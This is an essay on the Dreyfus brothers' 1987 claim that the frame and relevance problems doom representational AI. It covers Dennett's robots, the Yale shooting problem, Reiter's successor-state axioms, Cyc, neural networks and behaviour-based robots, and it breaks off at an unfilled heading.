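# The Dreyfus brothers' 1987 argument that the frame problem defeats representational AI

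## What the frame problem was before 1987

The frame problem arises for machines that store a description of the world. After such a machine acts, it must find out, without checking every part of the description, which parts still hold. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) raised this as a puzzle about logic in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. Philosophers of mind later used the name for the wider question of how anything that thinks picks out the few facts that matter in a situation from the many that do not.

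In 1987 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an industrial engineer, used the wider question to challenge AI research that relied on stored descriptions. Their chapter, "How to Stop Worrying about the Frame Problem Even though It's Computationally Insoluble", appeared in Zenon Pylyshyn's collection *The Robot's Dilemma*. They argued that a machine of this kind cannot tell which of its descriptions matter, and that skilled people avoid the difficulty because they do not work from stored descriptions. If they were right, this kind of AI was bound to fail at ordinary common sense.

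### Symbolic AI and its store of facts

The style in question was symbolic AI. Programmers wrote facts down as sentence-like expressions, wrote rules for deriving further expressions from them, and had the computer apply the rules. The stored expressions are representations: internal states that stand for something in the world and that the program uses in deciding what to do. (Writers differ on whether a representation must look like a sentence, and the difference matters for judging any AI that stores no sentences.)

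McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action would reach its goal. They thought that building intelligent machines as "fact manipulators" was the best bet, and expected it to succeed sooner than evolving programs by simulated natural selection. They also thought the evolutionary approach was dangerous, since a program that its designer did not understand "might get out of control". In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described a rival camp that used computers to model the brain. Its members worked on learning and statistics, while the symbolic camp worked on problem solving and logic. Their programs were neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical connection strengths that training adjusts.

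SHRDLU, a famous symbolic program that Terry Winograd finished at MIT in 1971, shows why stored facts need constant updating. It answered typed English and simulated a robot arm that moved blocks. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1992) reproduces a session in which the user asks for a big red block. A green block is in the way, so the program finds a free space for it, moves it there, and then picks up the red one. Each move makes some stored facts false and leaves the rest true. The green block's position changes, but its colour does not, and neither does the colour, size or position of any block the arm did not touch. The program must keep these facts correct because it uses them to make its next plan. A programmer can arrange this by hand for a few blocks, but McCarthy and Hayes wanted a general method.

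### The narrow frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it will get into conversation with whoever has that number. Their premises stated that the caller has the book and a telephone, that the book lists the number, that the other person is at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. These premises were not enough, because they did not exclude the possibility that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes had to add the hypothesis that the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home after the caller looks up the number, and they admitted that such additions were "quite ad hoc".

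A simpler case, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, makes the gap easier to see. It has two actions and two properties, and one rule for the effect of each action:

- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) holds.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) holds.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. Suppose also that two rules describe these actions. Painting an object gives it the new color, and moving an object puts it in the new place. The rules imply that A is blue just after the painting and that A is in the garden just after the move, but they don't imply that A is still blue in the garden. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every world where the premises are true, and both rules are true in a world where moving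 an object turns it green.

The direct repair is to write down what each action leaves alone. Formulas of this kind are frame axioms, and the example needs two:

- If Colour(x, c) holds before Move(x, p), it still holds afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) holds before Paint(x, c), it still holds afterwards.

The axiom about moving supplies the missing conclusion that A is still blue after it is moved to the garden. The axiom about painting isn't needed to prove the final state here, because the move replaces A's old position. But without the painting axiom, nobody could prove that A is still in the house between the painting and the move, or that A is still in the garden after the painting if the move came first.

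Two extra formulas are easy to write, but the number grows quickly as actions and properties are added. Each frame axiom covers one action and one property, so M actions and N properties require M×N frame axioms, minus the few pairs in which the action does change the property. The example has four pairs, two of which are real effects, so it needs two frame axioms. With 100 actions and 500 properties, there are 50,000 pairs. If each action changes three properties, the programmer has to write 49,700 frame axioms, compared with 300 statements of what does change. Each further action adds almost 500 more frame axioms.

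### Why logic cannot simply add that nothing else changes

A single statement that an action changes only what its own rule mentions ought to replace all the separate statements about what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes proposed something close to this. They would attach a group of properties to a "frame" and describe an action by the properties it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged", much as assigning a value to one variable in a computer program leaves the others alone.

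Ordinary logic cannot accommodate a presumption that gives way when better information arrives. It is monotonic, which means that adding premises can add conclusions but never remove one. Suppose the axioms include the statement that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and someone moves a red object into a pot of blue paint. Adding a formula about the paint's effect does not withdraw the conclusion that the object is still red, so the axioms now contradict each other. The programmer can write the pot of paint into the original axiom as an exception, but there will always be more exceptions to add. McCarthy and Hayes met the same problem in their example of a telephone call, which fails if someone has torn out the page, if the caller is blind, if the phone company printed the wrong number, and so on.

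Adding axioms that state which facts are relevant doesn't help either. In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, who wrote that a system with such axioms still derives "all the unwanted theorems, plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". The task requires a logic in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, and logicians eventually built versions good enough to settle the narrow frame problem.

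### The relevance problem and Dennett's three robots

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed that a planner should assume an action changes nothing except the changes listed in its definition. Dennett objected that nobody ever does just one thing. He imagines carrying a plate with a turkey sandwich from the kitchen to an armchair. If the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the planner will conclude that the turkey is still in the kitchen. A programmer can revise the definition to cover the turkey, but has to think of it first.

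Here the puzzle about logic leads to the relevance problem of how a system finds what matters in a situation without first examining everything that does not. Dennett introduced it with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

The robot R1 works out in good time that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out too. But the bomb is on the same wagon. R1 has this fact stored but never infers that the bomb will come along, so the bomb goes off beside the battery. R1 fails in the same way as the planner that loses the turkey, by deriving the intended effect and treating everything else as unchanged.

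The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before performing it. R1D1 considers pulling out the wagon. It proves that this won't change the colour of the room's walls, then starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. The bomb explodes before it finishes. Each step is valid, but a true description of a room has endless consequences, and R1D1 has no reason to deduce the one about the bomb before the one about the walls.

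The designers then give R2D1 a method for labelling consequences as relevant or irrelevant, and have it ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the door and does nothing. When they shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences, adding each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. The bomb explodes again. Even if all the labels are correct, R2D1 must derive and inspect each consequence before rejecting it, so it takes as long as R1D1 did without a filter.

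Dennett thought a robot needed a way to leave most of its knowledge untouched while using a portion that is "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration". To show that more knowledge would not help, he supposes that the robot R1D1 has perfect probabilities for everything it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door opens outwards, 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon as it moves. R1D1 still has to find the last number, the one it needs to save the battery, among all the others.

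A programmer also cannot mark the important facts once and for all, because relevance depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A rule for picking out the relevant facts therefore has to take account of the context, and the machine needs a way to recognise which context it is in.

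Minsky had offered one way of doing this with what he called frames. A Minsky frame is a data structure that describes a typical situation, with default facts filled in. For example, a program that has identified a scene as a birthday party can assume there is a cake without looking for one. The shared name has caused confusion, but the term "frame problem" does not come from Minsky's frames. Dennett granted that such programs behave quite naturally as long as events stay close to the stereotype. Otherwise, he wrote, they go wrong like an insect repeating a fixed routine, and they stay wrong until a programmer adds the missing case. He saw them as an attempt to solve in advance the particular frame problems a machine was likely to meet.

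Dennett did not count any of this against AI. When people get a midnight snack, they must somehow use the information that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. He thought anyone who believes that thinking has an explanation faces the problem of how people do this so quickly, and he credited AI with discovering that problem. He left open whether well-integrated habits might be enough to solve it, at least for routine activities. The Dreyfus brothers would defend a similar idea.

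### Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI up to 1979

Dennett listed Hubert Dreyfus among the "ideological foes of AI" who were tempted to name the frame problem as the field's cause of death. Just after citing Dreyfus's 1972 book, he also remarked that Dreyfus "never explicitly mentions" the problem. This seems to be true of that book. Its index has no entry for the frame problem, and Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, agrees that the first edition does not use the name. Reynolds adds that the revised 1979 edition emphasised the problem, which is a fair description of its subject matter, though it may not have used the name either. The index of the 1992 reprint, which includes the 1979 introduction, lists several pages for Minsky's frames but has no entry for the frame problem.

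Dreyfus took up the subject while teaching at MIT, after students told him that the theories of knowledge and perception in his courses were obsolete (Brey 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) attacked the assumption that people process all information in discrete steps, as a digital computer does. Seymour Papert of MIT replied, in an essay now online as Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that he had declared impossible some programs that a beginner could write. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) attacked four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of on-off switches, that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, that formal rules can capture all knowledge, and that the world consists of facts independent of one another.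 In the 1979 introduction, he wrote that adults have common sense because they have bodies, deal skilfully with material things and grow up in a culture. He considered common sense a form of know-how, and argued that a researcher who treats it as a store of facts will drown in a "welter of facts and beliefs" that somebody has to spell out for the machine. One of his examples was how the program SHRDLU used the word "own". When the user typed that the blue pyramid was his, SHRDLU added this to its database and could then answer questions about who owned what. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already observed that SHRDLU's only test of ownership was whether an object carried the tag "owned", and that real understanding would include such things as checking for a receipt. Dreyfus did not think receipts would be enough, because owning makes sense only within a community that has the practice.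 He argued that a computer, like a table, cannot own a box.

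## The 1987 chapter and the replies printed beside it

Hubert Dreyfus had long believed that common sense is know-how, but he later admitted that he had been unable to show why know-how could not be written down as facts and rules. In his introduction to the 1992 reprint of his book, he credited his brother with "the missing argument", a description of how people acquire skills. Their 1987 chapter builds on that description to argue, as its title indicates, that the frame problem is "computationally insoluble" but that people can stop worrying about it, because skilled action does not depend on solving it.

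### The argument in five steps

The brothers also made this case at length in other works. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Which facts matter depends on the context.
2. A program can recognise a context only by its features, and something must first pick out those features as relevant.
3. Picking them out takes a rule that holds only in some wider context, which the program must also recognise, and so on without end.
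4. People nevertheless cope with everyday situations, usually at once.
5. So people do not cope by applying rules to representations.

The claims about context and the regress come from Hubert's 1972 book and its 1979 introduction. The claims about people come mainly from *Mind over Machine*, the brothers' 1986 book for general readers, and from their 1988 and 1992 papers.

The example of the robot and the cup makes the first premise easy to accept. Dreyfus's own example is a program that bets on horses. If it stored each horse's age, jockey and past performance, it might beat an average human bettor. But a race can depend on other things, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A programmer could store facts about allergies and quarrels and label the ones that are useful for betting. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor on why this would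 not be enough. The jockey may ride badly because his mother died yesterday, and a programmer who stored the fact that bereaved people work less well would not think to label it "horse racing". A program could work out the connection for itself, but, like Dennett's second robot, it would also have endless other connections to work out.

### The birthday party and the regress of contexts

Dreyfus's main example is a children's story that Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's, used in his research around 1972. Penny and Janet go shopping for Jack's birthday. Janet wants to buy a kite, but Penny tells her that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. Any child knows that "it" means the new kite, although Jack's kite was mentioned last.

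A program with a Minsky frame for birthday parties can interpret part of the story. The frame fills in facts the story leaves out, such as that the presents are for Jack. It also sets up small routines that check for likely developments, such as a guest having to return a present. To interpret "it", the program also needs the default assumption that someone who has an object does not want another just like it.

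This default is false for dollar bills, cookies and marbles. Someone writing a story about marbles would not bother to mention the exception, so the programmer has to store it. But the exceptions have exceptions too, since one cookie is enough if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for a normal child, though not for a child who is mad about marbles. Dreyfus concluded that any rule about what is normal leads to an endless series of qualifications.

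The regress of contexts arises even earlier, when the program has to decide whether the birthday frame applies. If it encounters well-dressed babies and new toys, the occasion could be a birthday party or a beauty contest, and whether the toys or the clothes are the better clue depends on the occasion. The same problem arises in Minsky's discussion of chairs. He suggested that a program could identify an oddly shaped chair as "something one can sit on", but Dreyfus objected that this also describes saddles, thrones and toilets. For toy chairs, and chairs too delicate to use, Minsky wanted the program to respond to contexts of art or play. Dreyfus asked what features would identify art or play, which are much harder to describe than chairs.

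### Where the regress might stop

These examples make it very plausible that no list of exceptions is complete, but they do not show that a program needs a complete list. A regress is fatal only if every step calls for more interpretation. If a simple test can settle whether a rule applies, the program needs no further rule.

Roger Schank of Yale tried to build on a foundation of this kind. He described everyday events with eleven primitive acts, such as PTRANS (a change in an object's physical location), and combined them into "scripts" for stock situations like eating in a restaurant. Dreyfus replied that even motion depends on our purposes. He asked whether a man standing still in a moving elevator on an ocean liner is performing a PTRANS, and whether we all are as the Earth goes round the sun. A program could record the man's motion relative to the elevator, the ship and the sun, but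 it would still have to determine which of these matters.

Dreyfus accepted that the regress stops somewhere in people. He wrote that children begin with fixed responses, without which learning could never start, and later outgrow or override them. This narrows the argument considerably, because a machine that began with fixed responses and learned from there might also escape the regress. Dreyfus considered such a "child computer" and said that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of the day. His target was the attempt to program a fully formed adult intelligence.

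The final step is the weakest. If the regress is real, it rules out coping by applying explicit rules to explicit descriptions, but not every use of representations. In 1979 Dreyfus offered two accounts of what people do instead. In one, they need no representations, just as a swimmer learns the right movements through practice, without a description of her muscles. In the other, they sometimes use images or memories, so that someone wondering how Jack would feel about a second kite imagines being Jack. Such an image is still an internal state that stands for something. Dreyfus also conceded in 1979 that there might be no argument against the assumption that facts can capture our background understanding, and in 1992 that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. These passages do not support a word as strong as "insoluble".

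### From novice to expert

The brothers' alternative is skilled coping, a practised and unreflective response to a situation, which they hold does not rest on rules or representations. They support it with a model of learning in five stages. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarises the version in *Mind over Machine* with examples from driving and chess:

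| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10 | Exchanges pieces whenever the point values favour it |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens for an engine that races or strains | Recognises a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Attends to speed on an exit ramp and works out whether to slow down | Decides to attack the king and ignores losses elsewhere |
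| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do | Sees that it is time to attack, then calculates how |
| Expert | Lifts off the accelerator and brakes without deliberating | Sees the issue and the best move at once |

The relevance problem appears at the third stage. By then learners recognise more features than they can attend to, and no teacher can list every type of situation and what to look for in each. They have to choose a plan to determine what to ignore, and risk choosing the wrong one. Stuart thinks the emotional stake is essential, because joy and remorse strengthen the perspectives that work and weaken those that don't. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that trainees who did not stay emotionally involved stopped improving and eventually burned out. With enough experience, learners notice the important aspects of a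 situation without choosing a plan. Experts' brains have also gradually sorted similar-looking situations into classes that each call for a different response. Stuart quotes an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

On this account, people learn from past cases to respond to whole situations, and never have to search a store of facts for the relevant ones. The model also explains why programs built from experts' rules disappoint. In the lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) argued that asking experts for their rules forces them back to the first or second stage, so a program that follows those rules performs like a beginner.

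One objection is that experts still follow the rules without noticing, as Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of such programs, said of tying shoelaces. Hubert replied that one might as well say that cyclists who learned with training wheels now ride with invisible ones. The comparison shows that learning from a rule doesn't prove that someone still uses it, but they still might. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, called the hidden-rules view "exceedingly implausible, although it is not provably mistaken", citing the speed and ease of experts and how rarely they are aware of using a theory of their field.

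Herbert Simon's later view is a more serious rival, because it also explains the expert's speed. Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and Intuition*, treat Simon's account and the Dreyfuses' as the two main theories of intuition. As the brothers describe it, Simon's expert remembers tens of thousands of situations and the responses that worked, and retrieves the situations most like the present one. This account keeps representations but drops step-by-step problem solving. The brothers objected that Simon had not said what makes two situations similar. The objection is fair, since any two situations are alike in some respects and the expert must use the relevant ones, but it also applies to the brothers' own model. They say experience changes the connections in the brain until the expert responds appropriately, which leaves open how those changes come to track the right similarities. In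 *Mind over Machine* they had suggested that the brain might match holograms of whole situations, an idea Hubert later called "somewhat vague and implausible".

### The chess demonstration

The brothers also tried to demonstrate skilled coping directly. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master-level player while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. The adding was meant to fully occupy his analytical mind, so that any good moves had to come from somewhere else. Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games, and Stuart described his play as fluid and coordinated.

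This is good evidence that one strong player can find decent moves with very little time to calculate, but much weaker evidence about how he found them. Stuart's summary gives no scores, no number of games and no check on Kaplan's sums. It also mentions no comparison games without the adding, so readers cannot tell how much the adding hurt his play. Kaplan was the stronger player, so he might have played worse than usual and still come out ahead. He might also have done some calculation between the numbers, or looked ahead by picturing the board, which adding may hardly disturb. Even if he relied on recognition alone, the result fits Simon's theory just as well as the brothers'.

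Other critics argue that experts deliberate even at high speed. Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues that players think and deliberate consciously even in games that allow each side one minute in total. The psychologist Fernand Gobet complained that the brothers ignored decades of evidence that chess experts search through possible moves. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, replied that *Mind over Machine* has a section on experts who stop to deliberate because they are unsure. The book's claim that experts neither solve problems nor make decisions applies only "when things are proceeding normally". The book also says that a chess master may calculate a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively. This reply answers the charge that the model leaves out search, but it also makes the model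 harder to test, because a defender can class any deliberation as abnormal. Neither the demonstration nor the evidence of search settles how a few moves come to seem worth calculating, which is what matters for the relevance problem.

### McDermott, Hayes and Fodor

Pylyshyn (1987) placed chapters by Drew McDermott, Patrick Hayes and Jerry Fodor directly after the Dreyfus brothers' chapter in *The Robot's Dilemma*. All three are about the frame problem in general, and they are relevant to different parts of the brothers' argument.

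McDermott, an AI researcher, called his chapter "We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". He pointed to the "sleeping dog" strategy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the usual practice in symbolic programs. The program updates the facts that an action affects and leaves the rest unchanged. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but does not check the date or the colour of the teapot. The machine therefore doesn't have to re-examine everything it knows whenever it moves, but somebody still has to decide which facts it should update. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a robot that updates only the cup's position now has a false belief about the spoon.

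McDermott also observed that people miss consequences. A novice chess player can overlook a disastrous reply despite having all the information needed to foresee it. If people manage without a guarantee that they have thought of everything, a program can also stop before it has considered everything. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but the brothers' argument did not require people to be infallible. Hubert had already written that human bettors are no more omniscient than machines, but can recognise the relevance of a jockey's quarrel if they happen to hear of it. A program that stops early has to stop in roughly the right place, and human error does not show where that is. Fodor later made the same objection to using rules of thumb to limit what a system considers.

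In his chapter "What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't", Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, held that philosophers had confused the frame problem with other problems. He was right about the history of the term. If it means only the narrow frame problem, as he used it, the brothers were wrong to call it insoluble, since logicians have more or less solved it. But a machine with a perfect logic of change still has to find the facts that matter, so the brothers could make the same argument about the "relevance problem" and would need to change only their title.

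Fodor, a philosopher, agreed with the brothers about much more. He likened the frame problem to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and held that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else, as it can in science. He also objected to the sleeping dog strategy, which assumes that most actions leave most facts unchanged. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. One sentence of logic can state this change, so the number of axioms is not the difficulty. The strategy works only if the programmer has left properties like this out of the description, and Fodor asked what principle justifies leaving them out.

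Fast access does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone must first realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

Fodor accepted that relevance has no limits fixed in advance, but he did not give up representations. He believed that people think in an inner language. Rey (2018) recounts in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* that Fodor doubted a computational theory could explain central cognition, the general reasoning by which people form beliefs. He therefore had no explanation of how people find what matters. But his position shows that the brothers needed to assume that a mind with representations can find the relevant ones only by following rules.

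### What the argument predicts

Three forecasts follow from the argument, with different degrees of support in what the brothers wrote.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus explicitly forecast that symbolic AI will not reach everyday common sense. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, their 1988 paper, argues that if common sense is a skill, and skills rest on whole patterns, "we would expect symbolic representations to fail". Hubert had been more specific in 1972. His table of intelligent activities and the kinds of program suited to them listed "None" for translating natural language, solving riddles and recognising varied and distorted patterns. A program that understood ordinary stories on any subject, using only facts and rules that people had written for it, would refute the forecast.

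**(b) No computation over representations will solve the relevance problem.** The word "insoluble" in the chapter's title suggests this, and Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reads Hubert as blaming the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. But the regress concerns explicit rules and descriptions, so extending the forecast to every kind of representation is an inference. The forecast would be wrong if a machine reliably found what mattered in open-ended situations by using internal states that stand for things. If only sentence-like states count as representations, far fewer machines could be counterexamples.

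**(c) Any success will come from systems that learn from whole cases.** This forecast is an inference from the five-stage model. The brothers wrote in 1992 that the model "cried out" for neural networks, but they were far from confident that such networks would succeed. The forecast would be wrong if hand-written rules produced general common sense first.

The brothers gave no date for any of these. They came closest in the 1992 paper, where they remarked that their account of skill gave no ground for optimism about general artificial intelligence "in the next century".

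## What was tried from 1988 to 2017

### The Yale shooting problem

When the brothers' chapter appeared, logicians already had systems in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, and McCarthy had proposed a way to apply one to the narrow frame problem. An axiom states that a fact stays true after an event unless something about the case is abnormal, and the system assumes no more abnormalities than the other axioms require. If someone loads a gun and then waits, the axioms don't require anything abnormal about the wait, so the system should conclude that the gun is still loaded.

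Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this conclusion does not follow. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. An axiom states that a shot from a loaded gun kills. Everyone expects the victim to die, and this outcome involves one abnormality, because being shot is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive. But there is another outcome with only one abnormality, in which the gun comes unloaded during the wait, for no reason, and the victim survives. McCarthy's method favours neither outcome and supports only conclusions that hold in both, so it cannot prove that the victim dies. The example became known as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where Hanks and McDermott worked. The same problem arose in all three logics they considered.

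### One axiom per property

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, avoided the difficulty by going back to ordinary logic. As Brachman and Levesque (2005) explain in *Actions*, the programmer writes down every way in which an action can change a property, and assumes that the list is complete. A mechanical procedure then turns the list into one axiom for each property. Under this axiom, the property holds after an action if and only if the action caused it, or it held before and the action did not end it.

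If painting is the only thing that changes an object's colour, the axiom for colour is:

- Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. In words, x has colour c after an action exactly when the action was painting x colour c, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting it another colour.

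In the earlier example, someone paints object A blue and moves it to the garden. Moving is not painting, so the second half of the axiom applies and A is still blue. The axiom also covers telephoning, opening a door and everything else, because the letter a stands for any action.

With 100 actions and 500 properties, the programmer now needs 500 of these axioms instead of 49,700 frame axioms. They are short, too. If each action changes three properties, the programmer has only 300 changes to record, so the average axiom mentions fewer than one action. A new action means revising three axioms, where the old method meant adding almost 500. (Reiter's method also needs some housekeeping, such as an axiom for each action stating when it is possible.)

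The method gives the right answer to the Yale shooting problem. Waiting is not on the programmer's list of actions that unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. If the programmer later thinks of the pot of blue paint, she rewrites the colour axiom to include it. The old conclusion no longer follows because she has replaced the axiom it depended on, so the logic itself can stay monotonic.

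Reiter described his method in a subtitle as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". It works only when the outcomes of actions are certain, and the basic version cannot describe simultaneous actions or continuous movement. Murray Shanahan's 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem* kept McCarthy's idea of minimising but applied it to events and their effects. Shanahan's method assumes that no events occur and no actions have effects except those the axioms imply. This also rules out a gun that unloads itself. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Shanahan considers the narrow frame problem "more-or-less solved".

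A program still had the practical problem of inferring what stays the same after an action, which Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes from the problem of stating it. To produce a full description of the world after one action, a program may have to apply all 500 of Reiter's axioms, even though 497 properties have not changed. Thielscher instead used axioms that describe how an action updates the whole state.

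Reiter's method does not address the relevance problem, because it starts after somebody has decided which properties to describe and has listed everything that affects them. Even with a perfect set of axioms, Dennett's robot R1D1 would have no reason to consider the bomb before the colour of the walls.

### Cyc

Cyc, a database of common sense, was the most direct test of the brothers' forecast about symbolic AI. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and later continued it at his own company, Cycorp. His staff wrote down by hand facts that encyclopedias leave out because they are obvious, such as that people stop buying things when they die. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough of these facts to learn the rest on its own by reading ordinary text.

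According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, the system contained about 30 million assertions after forty years and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Companies and government agencies used it for particular jobs, but it never became able to teach itself by reading, and Liu considers it a failure as a route to general intelligence.

Cyc's engineers had to deal with context early on, because the database had to hold both that vampires do not exist and that Dracula is a vampire. They divided the database into thousands of "microtheories", each of which holds in its own context. A program still needs a way to choose the right microtheory, and the brothers expected this step to start a regress. General-purpose reasoning was also too slow over so many assertions, so the engineers added more than a thousand modules specialized for particular kinds of question.

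It is hard to believe that Cyc failed for lack of facts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recalled in 1988 that Minsky had once hoped a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, and Cyc ended up with something like a hundred times as many. Still, Lenat could always reply that the database was not finished, and one failed project does not prove that every such project will fail.

### The brothers on neural networks

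Neural networks, the main alternative to symbolic AI, had been out of favour for almost twenty years. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early one that learned to sort patterns. Minsky and Papert published a book on its limits in 1969, and most AI researchers concluded that networks were a dead end, although the book's theorems applied only to networks with a single layer. By 1988 networks with more layers had made the approach fashionable again. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called it "again a live option", but added that it might simply be "getting a deserved chance to fail".

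The Dreyfus brothers liked neural networks because training a network doesn't require a theory of the subject. The trainer supplies examples with the right answers, and a learning rule adjusts the connections until the network gives those answers. But the network must then handle new cases sensibly, and the brothers thought the relevance problem would return here, because the network has to detect which similarities matter.

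In their 1992 paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus give the example of a story about the US army, which they call a "legend". Researchers trained a network to distinguish photographs of a wood with tanks half hidden among the trees from photographs of the same wood without tanks. The network also did well on photographs from each set that the researchers had held back, but it failed completely on new pictures taken in the same wood. The researchers had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty wood on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. A legend is not evidence that this happened, but it illustrates the difficulty. The network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, and nothing in them indicated that it was the wrong one.

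A designer can prevent some mistakes of this kind by building a network that can learn only certain generalisations. The brothers accepted this for toy problems. In real life, though, the sensible generalisation depends on the context, and a network restricted in this way would have only the intelligence its designer had built in for one context. In 1988 they suggested that "perhaps" a network must share the human brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human desires and emotions, and a body that could get hurt. By 1992 they had dropped the "perhaps" and added socialisation to the requirements.

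The brothers had another reason for pessimism in 1992. A network has so many adjustable connections that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine how all of them should be set. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs for every training example but different outputs for everything else. Human experts tend to agree even though they learned from different cases. The brothers thought this was because beginners learn similar rules, which leave their brains similarly connected before they start learning from experience. A network would need something like a beginner's concepts before it started learning from cases, and nobody knew how to provide them.

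The brothers were right that examples alone cannot determine how a network handles new cases, which also depends on its design, starting state and learning rule. That does not mean these have to resemble a human brain's, since very different machines can give the same answers. Better examples also help. A few photographs of tanks on cloudy days would have ruled out shadows as the way to tell which pictures contained tanks. The brothers had no argument about how much a network could learn from a much larger and more varied set of examples.

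The Dreyfus brothers made an exception to their argument for isolated domains such as chess, in which human needs and social life hardly matter. In December 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero proved them right about chess by combining a neural network with search and beating Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero started with random connections and the rules of the game, without the beginner's concepts, and learned everything else by playing against itself.

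### Robots without a model of the world

Other researchers hoped that robots would avoid the problem by dealing with the world directly. Dreyfus reviewed several of these attempts in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). The title refers to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people mostly deal with things by using them, not by observing and describing them.

Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that consulted their sensors instead of storing a description of their surroundings. With no description to update, they avoided the narrow frame problem. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features and learned nothing. Brooks had decided what could be relevant when he chose their sensors. Dreyfus concluded that the robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. He made the same criticism of Pengi, a program by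 Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. Pengi classified each block by its role in the game, but a rule fixed the response to each role, and the program never learned that anything new was relevant.

This seems fair, because a machine that can detect only a handful of things, all of them useful, cannot show how to find the useful ones among thousands.

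Brooks and Dennett then tried to go from imitating insects to imitating people with Cog, a humanoid robot that they hoped would speak and handle objects. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and Dreyfus wrote that it had met none of its goals. Dennett told him that the project had progressed on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and that it had lacked graduate students. During his time at RAND, Stuart Dreyfus had compared claims of this sort to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon.

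### The rabbit's sense of smell

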